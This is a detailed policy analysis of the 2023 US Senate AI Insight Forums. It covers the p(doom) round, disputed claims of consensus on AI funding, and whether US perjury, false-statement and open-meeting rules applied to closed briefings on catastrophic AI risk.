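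Tegmark is a named witness, but he was also involved in the dispute. Henshall does not identify the other attendee or quote anyone else about the incident. "Shut him down" is Henshall's paraphrase, and it could mean that someone interrupted Tegmark, argued with him, or pointed out that the day's subject was innovation. The forum had 21 guests and lasted three hours, so a guest who cut him off may remember doing it to keep the meeting on time.

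There is better evidence that Tegmark planned to raise the subject. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), prepared for the same session, he describes a race to build uncontrollable AI and blames profit incentives for "reckless, runaway scaling". He also quotes an OpenAI blog post that called superintelligence "inherently part of the technological path we are on", and answers that nobody has to build it.

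Several other guests held a different view. Cohere dismissed existential fear as a distraction in its submission. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, concentrated on harms that AI was already doing, such as discrimination and wrongful imprisonment. She also wrote in her *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023) that "now is not the time to pause", which looks like a reply to the open letter that Tegmark's institute had organised. The investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto a week earlier that, in Miller's description, appeared to equate regulating AI with murder. Tegmark was clearly in a minority, but none of this identifies the person who silenced him.

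Miller lists Tegmark among the prominent guests and does not mention the exchange. Attendees Miller interviewed called the session "encouraging", "thoughtful", "civil" and "optimistic". Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that tension over regulation was "very visible in the room" but did not seem insurmountable. These accounts are compatible with Tegmark's, because a brief rebuff matters much more to the person rebuffed than to the other attendees.

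The organisers' texts barely mention catastrophic risk. In *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*, Schumer ended a list of harms with "the risk that this technology goes off the rails altogether". The next day, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, he told the Senate that without guardrails "the whole AI enterprise" could go off the rails, which may mean only that the industry could fail. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's summary of the session does not mention catastrophic risk.

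One of the October statements, *Written Statement by Steve Case* (2023), also contains a little evidence about the September forum. Case, who co-founded the internet company AOL, told the senators he understood that "the potential horrors of AI got a lot of airtime" there, and that he had heard some big companies had suggested slowing the growth of open-source AI. This is hearsay, since Case had not attended and named no source. But he was writing to people who had been in the room and could have corrected him, and his account fits the leaks about Bill Gates and Jack Clark.

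### The p(doom) round on 6 December

Miller reported that Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking all seventeen participants to give their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence in thirty seconds or less each. Nobody has published a definition of p(hope), but Schumer presumably meant the chance that such a system turns out very well. At thirty seconds each, the answers would have taken eight and a half minutes of the two-hour meeting.

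Miller reports how three of the seventeen responded:

- Malo Bourgon gave a p(doom) "somewhere in the double digits", in Miller's words. He did not think it useful to settle on an exact figure. He told Miller that a coin flip, two heads in a row and Russian roulette, which are chances of 50%, 25% and about 17%, were all unacceptably high.
- Stuart Russell rejected the question. He told Miller that doom is "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people are deciding what will happen and not forecasting the weather.
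- Hodan Omaar gave no number, and put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical but unproven ones, such as the particle-accelerator black hole in Omaar's written statement.

A fourth participant, Okezue Bell of the youth organisation Fidutam, described the debate to Miller but not his own answer. A fifth, who asked not to be named, called the round "kind of surreal" in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, and said that answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the topic had come up, but would not give his own p(doom).

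These accounts attribute no answer to the other fourteen people, including Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI. Miller and the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* name the two men as participants, but neither they nor Axios report what the men told Schumer. Their answers would have been the most valuable, because they were the only guests who could draw on a leading AI developer's unpublished test results.

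Even a full list of answers would be hard to interpret, because the question as reported is ambiguous. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that anybody builds AGI in the next few decades, and a 50% chance of disaster if they do. They could honestly answer 10% or 50%, depending on whether Schumer was asking about the future in general or about a future with AGI. The reports also don't mention a time limit, or whether "doom" meant extinction or any disaster for humanity. Bourgon's "double digits" looks milder than his written statement, in which he called extinction the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI with current knowledge, but the figure may allow for the chance that nobody builds such AI.

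Russell's objection to a single number is a good one. If strict licensing would make a disaster much less likely, a p(doom) partly measures how far the speaker trusts Congress to pass a licensing law. Schumer could have avoided this by asking for two probabilities, one with new rules and one without. Senators could then have seen from the difference how much each guest thought a law could achieve.

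### Were the people who answered zero the people with money at stake?

Russell told Miller that a number of people had put their p(doom) at zero, and that this "coincided almost perfectly" with having a financial interest in AI companies, as employees or investors. He was disappointed by how much people's interests dictated their beliefs. He was also a little surprised that the senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to a discussion about it.

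Testing this would take the seventeen answers, in the words people used, and a list of who stood to gain. Anyone can roughly compile the second from the guests' jobs. Six of the seventeen ran, worked for or invested in companies that develop or sell AI and related technology:

- Vijay Balasubramaniyan of Pindrop, which detects fake voices
- Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz
- Jared Kaplan of Anthropic
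- Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI
- Andrew Ng of AI Fund
- Robert Playter of the robot maker Boston Dynamics

Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific advised on biological risks, could go on either list. Omaar's think tank accepts donations from technology companies, so someone applying strict criteria might move Omaar to the other list too.

The answers themselves are missing, and the strength of the evidence depends on them. Suppose exactly four people said zero. If a financial stake made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the six is about 1 in 160. But "almost perfectly" leaves room for an exception. If one of the four was among the other eleven guests, the chance of a match at least that good would be about 1 in 10, which is weak evidence. Russell was recalling a quick round of answers at the start of a long meeting, and one slip of memory could make that much difference.

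The reported answers don't help identify the six, because Bourgon, Russell and Omaar were not among them and none of the three said zero. The written statements are more informative about the other side. Casado had listed "AI doomerism" as a leading technological risk, and Ng had estimated the chance of one route to extinction at less than 1 in 10 million, which someone with thirty seconds to speak could easily round to zero. Both men were investors, which is consistent with Russell's claim.

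Kaplan and Mądry are harder to fit into the claim. Kaplan's statement discusses catastrophic harm from a model acting on its own, and Mądry ran a team whose job was to measure catastrophic risks, so zero would have been an odd answer from either. If they gave higher figures, the zeros may still all have come from people with a stake, but the claim would describe only some investors and executives, not the industry as a whole.

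The direction of the bias is also disputed. Ng suspected large companies of exaggerating the danger, which would mean that people with a financial interest give high numbers. Russell and Ng each attributed the other side's view to money, and each theory is plausible for some companies.

Even a perfect match between guests' interests and beliefs would not prove that the interests determined the beliefs. People who think AI is harmless are more likely to invest in it or take a job building it, so the belief may come first. Telling which came first would require knowing what each guest thought before acquiring the stake. The organisers may also have invited investors sceptical of AI risk to balance Bengio, Bourgon and Russell, which would produce the same pattern even if it did not hold for investors in general.

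Russell also complained to Miller that people were doubting the risk without knowing how to control such a system. Nobody claimed to know how, he said, yet "a lot of people were saying there is no risk". His argument is sound against anyone who expects AGI soon, but not against those who doubt that it is coming, and the Washington Examiner reported that some participants were sceptical that it would arrive in the near term. Miller found that many attendees did expect it, and that they argued more over whether it should be the main worry.

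### What Schumer's texts and the Roadmap left out

Schumer's office posted his opening and closing remarks for the December session. It listed the opening text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), with the "statements made at the forum". The text does not contain the p(doom) question, the best-known thing he said that morning, although Schumer confirmed that he had raised the topic. In the text, he says he wants to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" and asks participants to avoid the usual comparisons of AI with fire, electricity or nuclear power. He also lists subjects for discussion, including AGI so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god".

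The closing text, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), has a similar problem. Its conclusions begin "After our discussion, I think we can all agree on a few important points," but staff probably drafted at least part of the statement beforehand. The first point, that AI is "the ultimate dual-use technology", repeats a phrase from the opening text.

Schumer said that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, but only if the leading developers took "a more modular and open approach". This was an unlikely point of consensus because Kaplan and Mądry represented two leading developers that sold access to closed models. No participant has mentioned them agreeing that their employers should be more open.

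Schumer's other two points were stronger than anything in the Roadmap's account of the same session. He said "we must create and enforce guardrails" to stop unscrupulous companies from starting a race to the bottom. He also called research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, "key to decreasing existential risk".

The Roadmap, published five months later, also reports agreement on research but describes a different purpose for it. The research should include standard baselines for assessing risk, to "better contextualize" the dangers of highly capable systems, which is useful but not the same as reducing those dangers. The word "align" appears only in a phrase about systems that "align with democratic values", which concerns what people want from AI, not whether they can control it.

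Enforceable guardrails also became weaker. The Roadmap encourages companies to test their systems and not to release any that fail industry standards. It recommends that congressional committees work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement" for testing before release. Its national security chapter recommends that committees define AGI, estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy.

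The Roadmap's milder title for the session, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", is less significant than it looks. Casado's statement and Miller's tracker both have the doomsday title in their headings, so participants knew the session by that name. The second to ninth forums all share their names with the Roadmap's policy chapters, and this one was probably renamed to match a chapter that also covers short-term risks. The summary under the new title still refers to preventing "doomsday scenarios".

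The Roadmap's account of the disagreement is fairly accurate. It reports that participants "varied substantially" in their concern about catastrophic and existential risks, and the Washington Examiner's sources also described a clear divide. It notes that several people wanted to deal with existing harms first, as a way of preparing for later ones, which matches Bell's account. But it describes the least worried participants as "very optimistic about the future of AI", whereas Russell heard people say there was no risk. Senators can't easily argue with optimism, but they could have asked people to defend the factual claim that there was no risk.

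The summary also omits the argument over motives. Omaar told Miller that participants discussed whether alarm about AI was sincere or served other ends, such as regulatory capture. Unnamed attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the theory that companies like OpenAI wanted regulation to keep rivals out. Ng and Casado had both put versions of that theory in writing, so the rejection can't have been unanimous, and the unnamed attendees may have been people who disagreed with them.

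Schumer also told reporters that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risk than he had expected, according to Axios. In the Washington Examiner's broader account, he said the panellists in general took a calmer approach than the many experts who had warned about AI.

If Axios is right, it is unclear whom Schumer meant, because he named nobody. Bengio, Bourgon and Russell were the obvious people to expect alarm from, but their statements were as alarmed as anything the Senate received that year, and Russell left complaining about the sceptics. Schumer may have been thinking of Kaplan, who had written that existing systems posed no imminent concern, or of Mądry, but that is a guess.

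### Did everyone agree on $32 billion?

The Roadmap's most specific claim of consensus is in its summary of the October forum. According to the senators, all the attendees agreed that the federal government should spend at least as much on AI research as the National Security Commission on AI had recommended: $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and each year after. Eric Schmidt chaired the Commission, which published its final report in 2021. The Roadmap's first recommendation is to reach $32 billion a year as soon as possible.

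Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Henshall that Schumer had asked for a show of hands on whether AI innovation would require significant federal funding, and that every hand went up. After the meeting, Senator Rounds gave reporters the three annual figures as estimates of what the country would need. Axios' *Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding* (2023) also quotes Schumer's account to reporters. The table sets out the versions in order.

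| When | Source | Who agreed | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October, during the forum | Venkatasubramanian, in Henshall | Everyone, by show of hands | Innovation would require "significant" federal funding |
| 24 October, closing text | Schumer | "Almost all of the experts" | "Robust, sustained federal investment", which the Commission had put at $32 billion a year or more |
| 24 October, to reporters | Schumer, in Axios | "Participants" | "At a minimum $32 billion" |
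| 25 October, Senate floor | Schumer | Everyone on the principle, "just about everybody" on the figure | Significant resources, with $32 billion as "a floor, not a ceiling" |
| May 2024 | The Roadmap | "All of the attendees" | At least $8 billion, $16 billion and $32 billion over three fiscal years |

According to Schumer's floor speech, everyone supported significant spending, and nearly everyone supported the figure. The Roadmap merges these claims and reports unanimous support for a schedule of payments. Nothing in the earlier accounts suggests that the guests voted on the yearly amounts.

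The written statements provide an independent check, and the clearest support comes from *Written Statement by John Doerr* (Doerr, 2023). Doerr, who chairs the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, asked Congress to adopt the Commission's plan to double non-defence funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That means $8 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025, so Doerr endorsed the whole schedule.

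Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came nearest to contradicting the Roadmap. In his *Statement of Rafael Reif* (2023), he supported much more money for university research and mentioned the Commission's numbers, but wrote, "I do not have a precise spending level to recommend." He cared more about where the money went, and warned that a large total could still produce poor results if universities were neglected or the money served only national security. He could readily have raised a hand for "significant" funding, and he may also have agreed to the figures in the room, but he had not endorsed them in writing.

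Six other statements support public spending of some kind without endorsing the schedule:

- Case asked for the rest of the $10 billion that Congress had authorised for regional technology hubs. By his count it had provided only 5%, so about $9.5 billion remained.
- Givens (2023), in *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, wanted research money for ways to test AI systems and reduce the harm they do.
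- Nelson wanted Congress to authorise or fund tools for assessing risk and auditing AI.
- Tegmark wanted more federal research on the safety of advanced AI.
- Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *Remarks delivered by Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, backed a bill to create a national research resource, which would give academics access to computing power.
- Cohere wanted support for research on imminent risks, alongside its requests for contracts and tax credits.

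One of these eight statements endorses the Commission's figures. Even if the other twelve statements that the senators posted did too, that would be only thirteen of the 21 participants. The archive has 20 statements because it has none from Tyler Cowen. Leaving the figures out of a written statement doesn't imply disagreement, and participants may well have accepted them when somebody mentioned them. But the written statements don't show that "all of the attendees agreed", and the evidence from the room concerns a vaguer question.

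The eight also wanted money for different things. Doerr wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, while Givens, Nelson and Tegmark wanted better ways to find out whether AI systems were safe. All of them could raise a hand for funding "AI innovation", and the Roadmap's $32 billion total does not show how much each would have wanted to spend on safety.

One guest, Ylli Bajraktari, had a personal connection to the figures because he had been the Commission's executive director. He and Schmidt later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness, as he recounts in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*. His agreement with the Commission's recommendation is hardly independent support for it.

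Accounts of the September show of hands changed in a similar way. Schumer said that day that the question was whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. According to his October closing text, the first forum had agreed that government must support "American-led AI innovation" as well as create guardrails. The Roadmap also puts "fostering AI innovation" first, and it omits the word "regulating". The guests had not voted on innovation, though some who wanted regulation may have been glad to see it added.

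The Roadmap's summary of the ninth forum, on national security, also reports less disagreement than participants described. It records agreement that the United States would need "robust investments" in AI to stay ahead of its adversaries. Matthew Biggs, president of a union of professional and technical engineers, told Miller that he had objected when technology companies urged the government to "make big bets on AI". He wanted strict oversight of the billions involved.

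Two civil liberties groups at the same session, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, had objected in writing to rules that exempt intelligence and defence agencies from AI safeguards. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU told Miller that Congress should act before flawed systems became entrenched. The Roadmap's paragraph on the session, in an appendix, mentions neither the exemptions nor the oversight of spending. The same appendix links to all three participants' statements three pages earlier.

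## What the law attaches to a false or private statement

The senators had no legal duty to record what guests told them at the forums, and a guest who lied there would probably not have committed a crime. Most American rules that punish false statements to Congress or require a transcript apply to committees, but four senators convened the forums on their own initiative rather than through a committee.

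### Perjury and the oath

Perjury is a federal crime under section 1621 of title 18 of the US Code, *Perjury generally*. A person commits it by taking an oath before "a competent tribunal, officer, or person" and then wilfully stating "any material matter which he does not believe to be true". A statement is material if it could influence the decision the listeners have to make.

Nobody swore in the guests at the forums, so no remark there could be perjury. The perjury statute also covers certain documents signed under penalty of perjury, but nothing suggests that the organisers asked for such a declaration on the written statements.

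Swearing in the guests might not have been enough to expose them to a perjury charge. Section 1621 requires an oath before a competent tribunal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*. In *Christoffel v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court overturned a union leader's perjury conviction on that ground, because prosecutors had not proved that enough members of the House committee were present when he testified. A senator may administer an oath in a matter pending before the Senate or one of its committees. A defence lawyer would have argued that a general discussion of AI was not a pending matter and that a round table did not qualify as a competent tribunal.

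### The false-statements law and its exception for Congress

Section 1001 of the same title covers unsworn statements and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the speaker knowingly and wilfully made a materially false statement about a matter within the jurisdiction of one of the three branches of the US government. For matters within Congress's jurisdiction, they must also prove that the statement fits one of two categories.

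As passed in 1934, the law covered lies to "any department or agency of the United States". In 1955 the Supreme Court read those words to include Congress and the courts. It overruled that decision in *Hubbard v. United States* (1995), a case about a man who had put falsehoods in unsworn papers for a bankruptcy court, and held that a court is neither a department nor an agency. Lower courts concluded that Congress was not one either, so for almost seventeen months the law did not cover unsworn lies to Congress.

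Both chambers wanted to fix this but disagreed about how broad the law should be. The Senate's bill would have covered any false statement to any part of Congress, including a single member's office. The House Judiciary Committee's *Government Accountability Act of 1996* (1996) explains why the House wanted a narrower law. Committee members feared that people would stop writing to Congress, or testifying, if an error might lead to prosecution. They also rejected the argument that prosecutors could be trusted to use a broad law with restraint.

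The compromise became subsection (c) of section 1001, through the U.S. Congress' *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* (1996). In Congress, the law now applies only to:

- administrative matters, such as expense claims, job applications and documents that a law or rule requires someone to submit; and
- an "investigation or review" under the authority of "any committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress", if it follows the rules of the House or Senate.

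### Would a forum have counted?

The forums' written statements were probably not administrative documents, because the organisers asked for them but no law or rule required them. A prosecutor would therefore have had to show that a forum was an investigation or review conducted by somebody with the right kind of authority.

The forums fit Arlen Specter's idea of a "review" quite well. Specter, the Pennsylvania Republican who steered the bill through the Senate, wanted the word to cover inquiries into "proposals to improve Federal law", according to the Congressional Record (1996) for 27 September. But he was describing reviews by committees. He added that the law would not apply to opinion or argument, or to statements made to individual members who were not acting as part of a committee's investigation or review.

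A prosecutor's best remaining argument is that the majority leader's office is an "office of the Congress". A decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, *United States v. Bowser* (Griffith, 2020), gives it some support. David Bowser was chief of staff to Representative Paul Broun of Georgia, whose office had paid a consultant more than $40,000 of public money while the consultant coached Broun for campaign debates. Bowser misled the Office of Congressional Ethics, an independent body within the House that looks into possible misconduct. His lawyers argued that its review was voluntary, so he had no duty to hand over his emails. The court disagreed and upheld his conviction for concealing them.

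So an inquiry can fall under section 1001 even if nobody has to take part. Schumer's office differs from the ethics office, though, because the House created the ethics office by resolution to review allegations, while the Senate passed no resolution creating the forums. Specter's examples of offices were the General Accounting Office, the Congressional Budget Office and the Capitol Police, all permanent bodies with their own duties.

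The House sponsors read the compromise more narrowly than Specter did. In the debate of 25 September (Congressional Record, 1996), Bill McCollum of Florida said that the chairman of a committee, subcommittee, office or commission would ordinarily start a review, and that routine fact-gathering by staff would not count. Mel Watt of North Carolina said that the law would protect legislative advocacy by lobbyists and the public, because people exaggerate in the heat of an argument. Much of what executives told the forums was legislative advocacy, including Krishna's argument against licensing.

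A prosecutor might instead have pointed to the Senate committees that were already holding hearings on AI in 2023. The same appeals court had largely ruled out that argument in an earlier case, *United States v. Pickett* (Sentelle, 2004). Weeks after somebody mailed anthrax to a senator, James Pickett, a Capitol Police officer, left a small pile of sweetener at a security post with a note inviting colleagues to inhale it. A jury convicted him of making a false statement. The government argued that the joke had caused an investigation, and that the anthrax investigation was going on at the time.

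The court rejected both arguments and threw out the conviction. It held that a false statement must be made in an existing investigation or review. A statement made at the same time as an investigation does not qualify, even if it is about the same subject. By that reasoning, a false claim to the forum would not have counted as a false claim to the Judiciary Committee just because the committee was studying AI and its members attended.

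A forum therefore probably fell outside section 1001. No court appears to have decided whether a party leader's office counts, or how much organisation a "review" needs, and the 1996 speeches conflict. But courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and Griffith and Sentelle both kept close to the statute's wording.

Obstruction of Congress, under section 1505, is easier to rule out. The section covers inquiries by either chamber or by a committee, including a joint committee, and a working group of four senators is neither a chamber nor a committee. The trial judge acquitted Bowser of this offense because the ethics office was also neither, and Griffith affirmed the acquittal.

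A speaker takes even less legal risk by staying silent. Bowser had to produce his emails because the form he received included a request for specific documents and a warning about section 1001, and required him to certify that his answer was complete. In an earlier case that Griffith discusses, the court held that starting to answer questions does not create a duty to disclose every relevant fact. An executive who praised a company's safety work to the forum but left out a failed test would not have concealed anything in the legal sense.

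### How rarely prosecutors charge people

Even where the laws clearly apply, prosecutors seldom use them against people who mislead Congress about policy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001* lists vouchers, payroll papers and financial disclosure forms as the documents that had most often led to charges. When the House Judiciary Committee wrote its report, it knew of no prosecution under section 1001 for opinions given in unsworn testimony.

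The most quoted figure is from a 2007 law review article by P. J. Meitl, who counted six people convicted of perjury or related charges for lying to Congress since the 1940s. The count is old and presumably leaves out false expense claims and disclosure forms. It can't show what share of liars escaped conviction, because nobody knows how many people lied. It is good evidence only that a witness who considers the odds of conviction has little to fear.

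Prosecutions, when they happen, tend to concern facts that investigators can check. Jackson's *Memorandum and Order* describes charges against Jeffrey Levine, a witness in a House subcommittee's inquiry into false data in applications to sell generic drugs. The government charged him with perjury for sworn testimony in 1989 and with a false statement for a text sent to the subcommittee's staff beforehand. In 2018 Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty to making false statements in a letter to the two congressional intelligence committees. He had written that work on a proposed Trump tower in Moscow ended in January 2016, but it had continued for months after that.

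Both cases show that a written statement sent in advance can lead to charges, but Levine and Cohen were writing to committees and the forum guests were not.

### The Senate's rule on open meetings

Standing Rule XXVI, which the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* prints in full, governs how committees work. A committee must announce most hearings a week ahead, and its witnesses must file written statements at least a day before they appear. Its meetings must be open unless a majority of its members vote in public, by name, to close them. They may do so for only six kinds of reason:

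- national defence or confidential foreign relations;
- the committee's own staffing and management;
- protecting a person from disgrace or an invasion of privacy;
- protecting informers and criminal investigations;
- trade secrets and certain confidential business information; and
- matters that another law or regulation requires to stay confidential.

A wish for franker discussion is not on the list of reasons for closing a committee meeting. A committee could perhaps have closed parts of the ninth forum, on national security, or a discussion of one company's trade secrets. It would have struggled to justify closing all of the first forum, where 22 people gave general views on AI policy.

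A committee must make a full transcript or recording of every meeting, open or closed, unless a majority of its members vote not to. It must also put a recording or transcript of each open meeting online within 21 business days. For the 13 September forum, that deadline would have fallen in mid-October.

The rule applies to standing, select and special committees, and the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was none of these. Most members of several committees may well have attended on 13 September, but they were not meeting as committees. The organisers therefore did not have to vote before meeting in private or without a transcript. They also did not have to let the minority party choose witnesses, as a committee must if most of its minority members ask. This probably mattered less than the missing transcript, because two Republicans were among the hosts.

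The forums also lacked a committee's power to *subpoena*, or legally compel, witnesses and documents. Guests attended voluntarily and could have left if they disliked a question.

### Freedom of information and lobbying reports

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but its definition of an agency excludes Congress. A reporter therefore cannot use it to demand Schumer's notes of the forums or the companies' emails to his staff. The act would cover such a document only if an agency held a copy.

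Historians will have trouble getting records too. Under Rule XXVI, committee records belong to the Senate, and chairmen must keep them separate from their own office papers. Most Senate records open to researchers after 20 years. By long custom, senators own their office papers, so any notes Schumer's staff took are probably his to donate, keep or destroy.

Lobbying law makes a little more public, but not what people said. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and companies that employ their own lobbyists, to register and file quarterly reports. Communicating with a member of Congress on a client's behalf about legislation generally counts as a *lobbying contact*. The act exempts testimony before "a committee, subcommittee, or task force of the Congress" and written responses to an official's request for specific information.

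Neither exception clearly covers the forums. The working group was not a committee, and the act does not define "task force". The exception for requested information covers only written information, so it cannot apply to what guests said aloud. It might apply to their written statements, but an invitation to submit up to five pages on a broad subject is hardly a request for specific information.

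The uncertainty makes little practical difference. A person counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one contact and spending at least a fifth of their time working for that client on lobbying over three months, so no chief executive would have had to register because of one visit. The quarterly reports also list subjects and total spending, but not the arguments made. Google's report could show that the company had lobbied the Senate on AI, but not whether Pichai mentioned catastrophic risk.

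Specter noted in 1996 that section 1001 would cover false filings under this act, since the law requires companies to submit them. A company that knowingly understated its lobbying costs could therefore be committing a crime, but an executive who misdescribed a dangerous model to the forum probably would not be.

### The Security Council's rules

The Council invited Clark under rule 39, which covers people "whom it considers competent for the purpose". Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws (2020), who wrote the standard book on Council procedure, explain that if a member objects, an invitation needs nine votes in favour. In October 2020 Russia proposed José Bustani, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, as a briefer on Syria. Three members voted for Bustani, six voted against and six abstained. Russia's representative then read out Bustani's speech as part of a national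 statement.

The Council had rejected proposed rule 39 invitations by vote on only two earlier occasions, in 1981 and 2018. In those cases and in 2020, members objected to whom the person represented or questioned whether they had relevant knowledge. Members vote before the person speaks, so they cannot use that vote to punish a false briefing, although they could use a later one to keep the speaker from returning.

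The rules on publicity are much stronger than those on truthfulness. The UN Security Council's *Reglamento provisional del Consejo de Seguridad* (1982), the Spanish edition of the current rules, covers meetings and records in rules 48 to 57. The Council meets in public unless it decides otherwise. The UN must give members the verbatim record by 10 a.m. on the next working day, and states that took part have two working days to ask for corrections. For a private meeting, the Council may decide to have the record made in a single copy, which the Secretary-General keeps. A closed Council meeting can therefore leave a better record than the Senate forums did.

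The Council's rules contain no oath for briefers and no penalty for misleading the Council. American law probably doesn't penalize it either, because section 1001 covers matters within the jurisdiction of the US government, and a Council meeting isn't one. So Clark could probably have told members something false about Claude without committing any of the crimes discussed here.

### One sentence in four settings

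Suppose an AI executive says, "We would stop training if our safety tests failed." A year later, the company's new model fails a safety test because it can help someone make a biological weapon, and the company keeps training it.

The broken promise does not prove that the executive lied. They may have meant it and changed their mind, or a successor or the board may have overruled them. To prove a lie, a prosecutor would have to show that the executive knew when they spoke that the company would carry on.

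Bowser's case shows that this is possible. He told investigators that "we had no intention at all of doing anything on the political side". The jury could compare this with what he did at the time. He had interviewed the consultant at the Republican Party's congressional campaign offices and had asked for help with a debate two hours after hiring him. In the AI case, the equivalent would be an email from the same week telling engineers to continue whatever the tests found. Without one, the executive's lawyers could also argue about what "failed" means and whether a pause of one afternoon would count as "stop".

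| Setting | Could the executive face charges if they never meant it? | How would anyone prove what they said? | Could senators or Council members follow up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn committee hearing | Yes, for perjury | Official transcript, usually with video | Yes |
| Unsworn committee hearing | Perhaps, under section 1001 | The same | Yes |
| Senate forum | Probably not | Memories and leaks, or a written statement if it contains the promise | Only the moderators, at the first forum |
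| Security Council | Probably not | Verbatim record and video | Yes, but nobody questioned Clark |

Whether section 1001 covers false statements at an unsworn hearing depends on whose 1996 speech a court follows. On Specter's reading, a hearing on proposed AI laws would be a review, so the section would apply. McCollum wanted "unsworn congressional testimony" to be free from the fear of prosecution for misstatements. False statements in an executive's prepared testimony might be easier to prosecute than those in spoken answers, because Rule XXVI requires witnesses to file prepared testimony and section 1001 covers documents that a rule requires. A defence lawyer would reply that prepared testimony is not an administrative matter. The transcript would be the same whether or not the committee had administered an oath.

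The questions asked would matter more than the oath in both kinds of hearing. A senator could ask which score counts as a failure, who gives the order to stop, and whether any model has failed already. An answer such as "No model has ever failed" is a statement of fact that the company's test records could disprove.

In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked a film producer whether he had ever had any Swiss bank accounts. He truthfully replied that his company had had one, but didn't mention his own. The Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, and that the questioner must notice the evasion and ask a more precise question.

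A critic who accused a speaker at the forum of lying would first have to prove what the speaker said. Reporters printed half a dozen versions of one remark that Musk made into their microphones, so a guest's memory of a conditional promise would be easy to dispute. One person might remember "would stop" and another "would consider stopping". If a company had put the promise in writing, as Anthropic did with its implied pause in training, the wording would be certain.

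Nobody could prosecute the executive for a false statement to the Security Council, but anyone could compare the video with the company's later announcement. A public speech can also fall under American securities law, which prohibits misleading statements of material fact in connection with the sale of shares, whether or not the speaker is under oath. Investors can hardly claim that a statement made in a closed room misled them.

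Most of what the companies told governments about catastrophic risk was harder to prosecute than this promise. Specter excluded opinion and argument from section 1001. A prediction that AI may transform the world within a decade, or a p(doom), cannot be false when it is made, although the speaker may not believe it. If an executive told Schumer 2% under oath and told colleagues 30%, the statement to Schumer might be perjury, because perjury under section 1621 depends on what the speaker believes. The colleagues would be the most likely to expose it, but only if they knew what the executive had told Schumer.

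For claims like these, a public record is usually more useful than an oath. Employees, rival researchers and later senators can use it to compare what an executive said with what the company knew and did, without having to prove a crime to a jury. An oath is most useful for facts that only the company has. A committee could have subpoenaed the test results behind Kaplan's reassurance about existing systems and questioned Kaplan about them under oath.

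## Whether closed doors make speakers more candid

The four hosts closed the forums to reporters and the public because they wanted an "unvarnished discussion". They gave up a transcript, the legal penalties that can follow false testimony to a committee and, at the first session, most senators' chance to ask questions. This made sense only if closing the doors made guests more candid. Nobody tested this at the forums, but economists have spent two decades studying how a change in secrecy affected debate at the US Federal Reserve.

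### The case for a private round table

The best argument for the forums is that experts could answer one another. Witnesses at a hearing mostly answer senators, who may not know enough to question a bad claim. Miller describes two exchanges in which one guest challenged another. At the fourth forum, Hoan Ton-That described how Clearview had helped Ukraine identify Russian soldiers, and a labour leader replied that people had also used facial recognition to watch workers and unmask protesters. At the fifth, with an Adobe director present, Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League raised reports that Adobe had sold AI-generated images of the Israel-Gaza conflict. Adobe had labelled the images as synthetic, but Eisenstat thought labels did not prevent all the harm once the images spread.

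Eisenstat repeated the point to Miller in an interview, so she was evidently willing to make it in public. Her interview doesn't rule out that some guests spoke more freely in private, since a guest who said something in confidence would be unlikely to repeat it to a reporter.

More than 65 senators attended the first forum in September, while a committee has only about twenty members. The hosts could also cite this turnout in favor of closed doors, but the famous guests probably explain it better, since attendance fell at the later forums, which were just as private. Cynthia Lummis told reporters that she had expected a "nothingburger" and had learned a lot.

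Two people reported less conflict than they had expected. Senator Young said before the seventh forum that he was "frankly a little surprised" at how little the guests had disagreed about the role of government. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation expected a fight over open-source models at the sixth forum, since the public debate had been divisive, but did not see one. The chief critics of open models were probably just absent. Surman blamed some of the big AI laboratories for leading the campaign against those models, and none of the five large developers sent anyone to the sixth forum. People may also posture less without an audience.

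### Warren's and Hawley's objections

Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. She also told Axios that the companies were getting "special treatment", as Confino reported in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (2023). Her objection is strongest when applied to claims that outsiders need to check. If a company's claims about its own product may shape a law, rival researchers, employees and customers should hear them, because they are the people most likely to notice a false one.

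Schumer could fairly answer that the committees, which can hold public hearings, would take over afterwards. But senators still use what they learned in private when they work in public, and outsiders can't tell which parts of a bill began with a claim that only senators heard.

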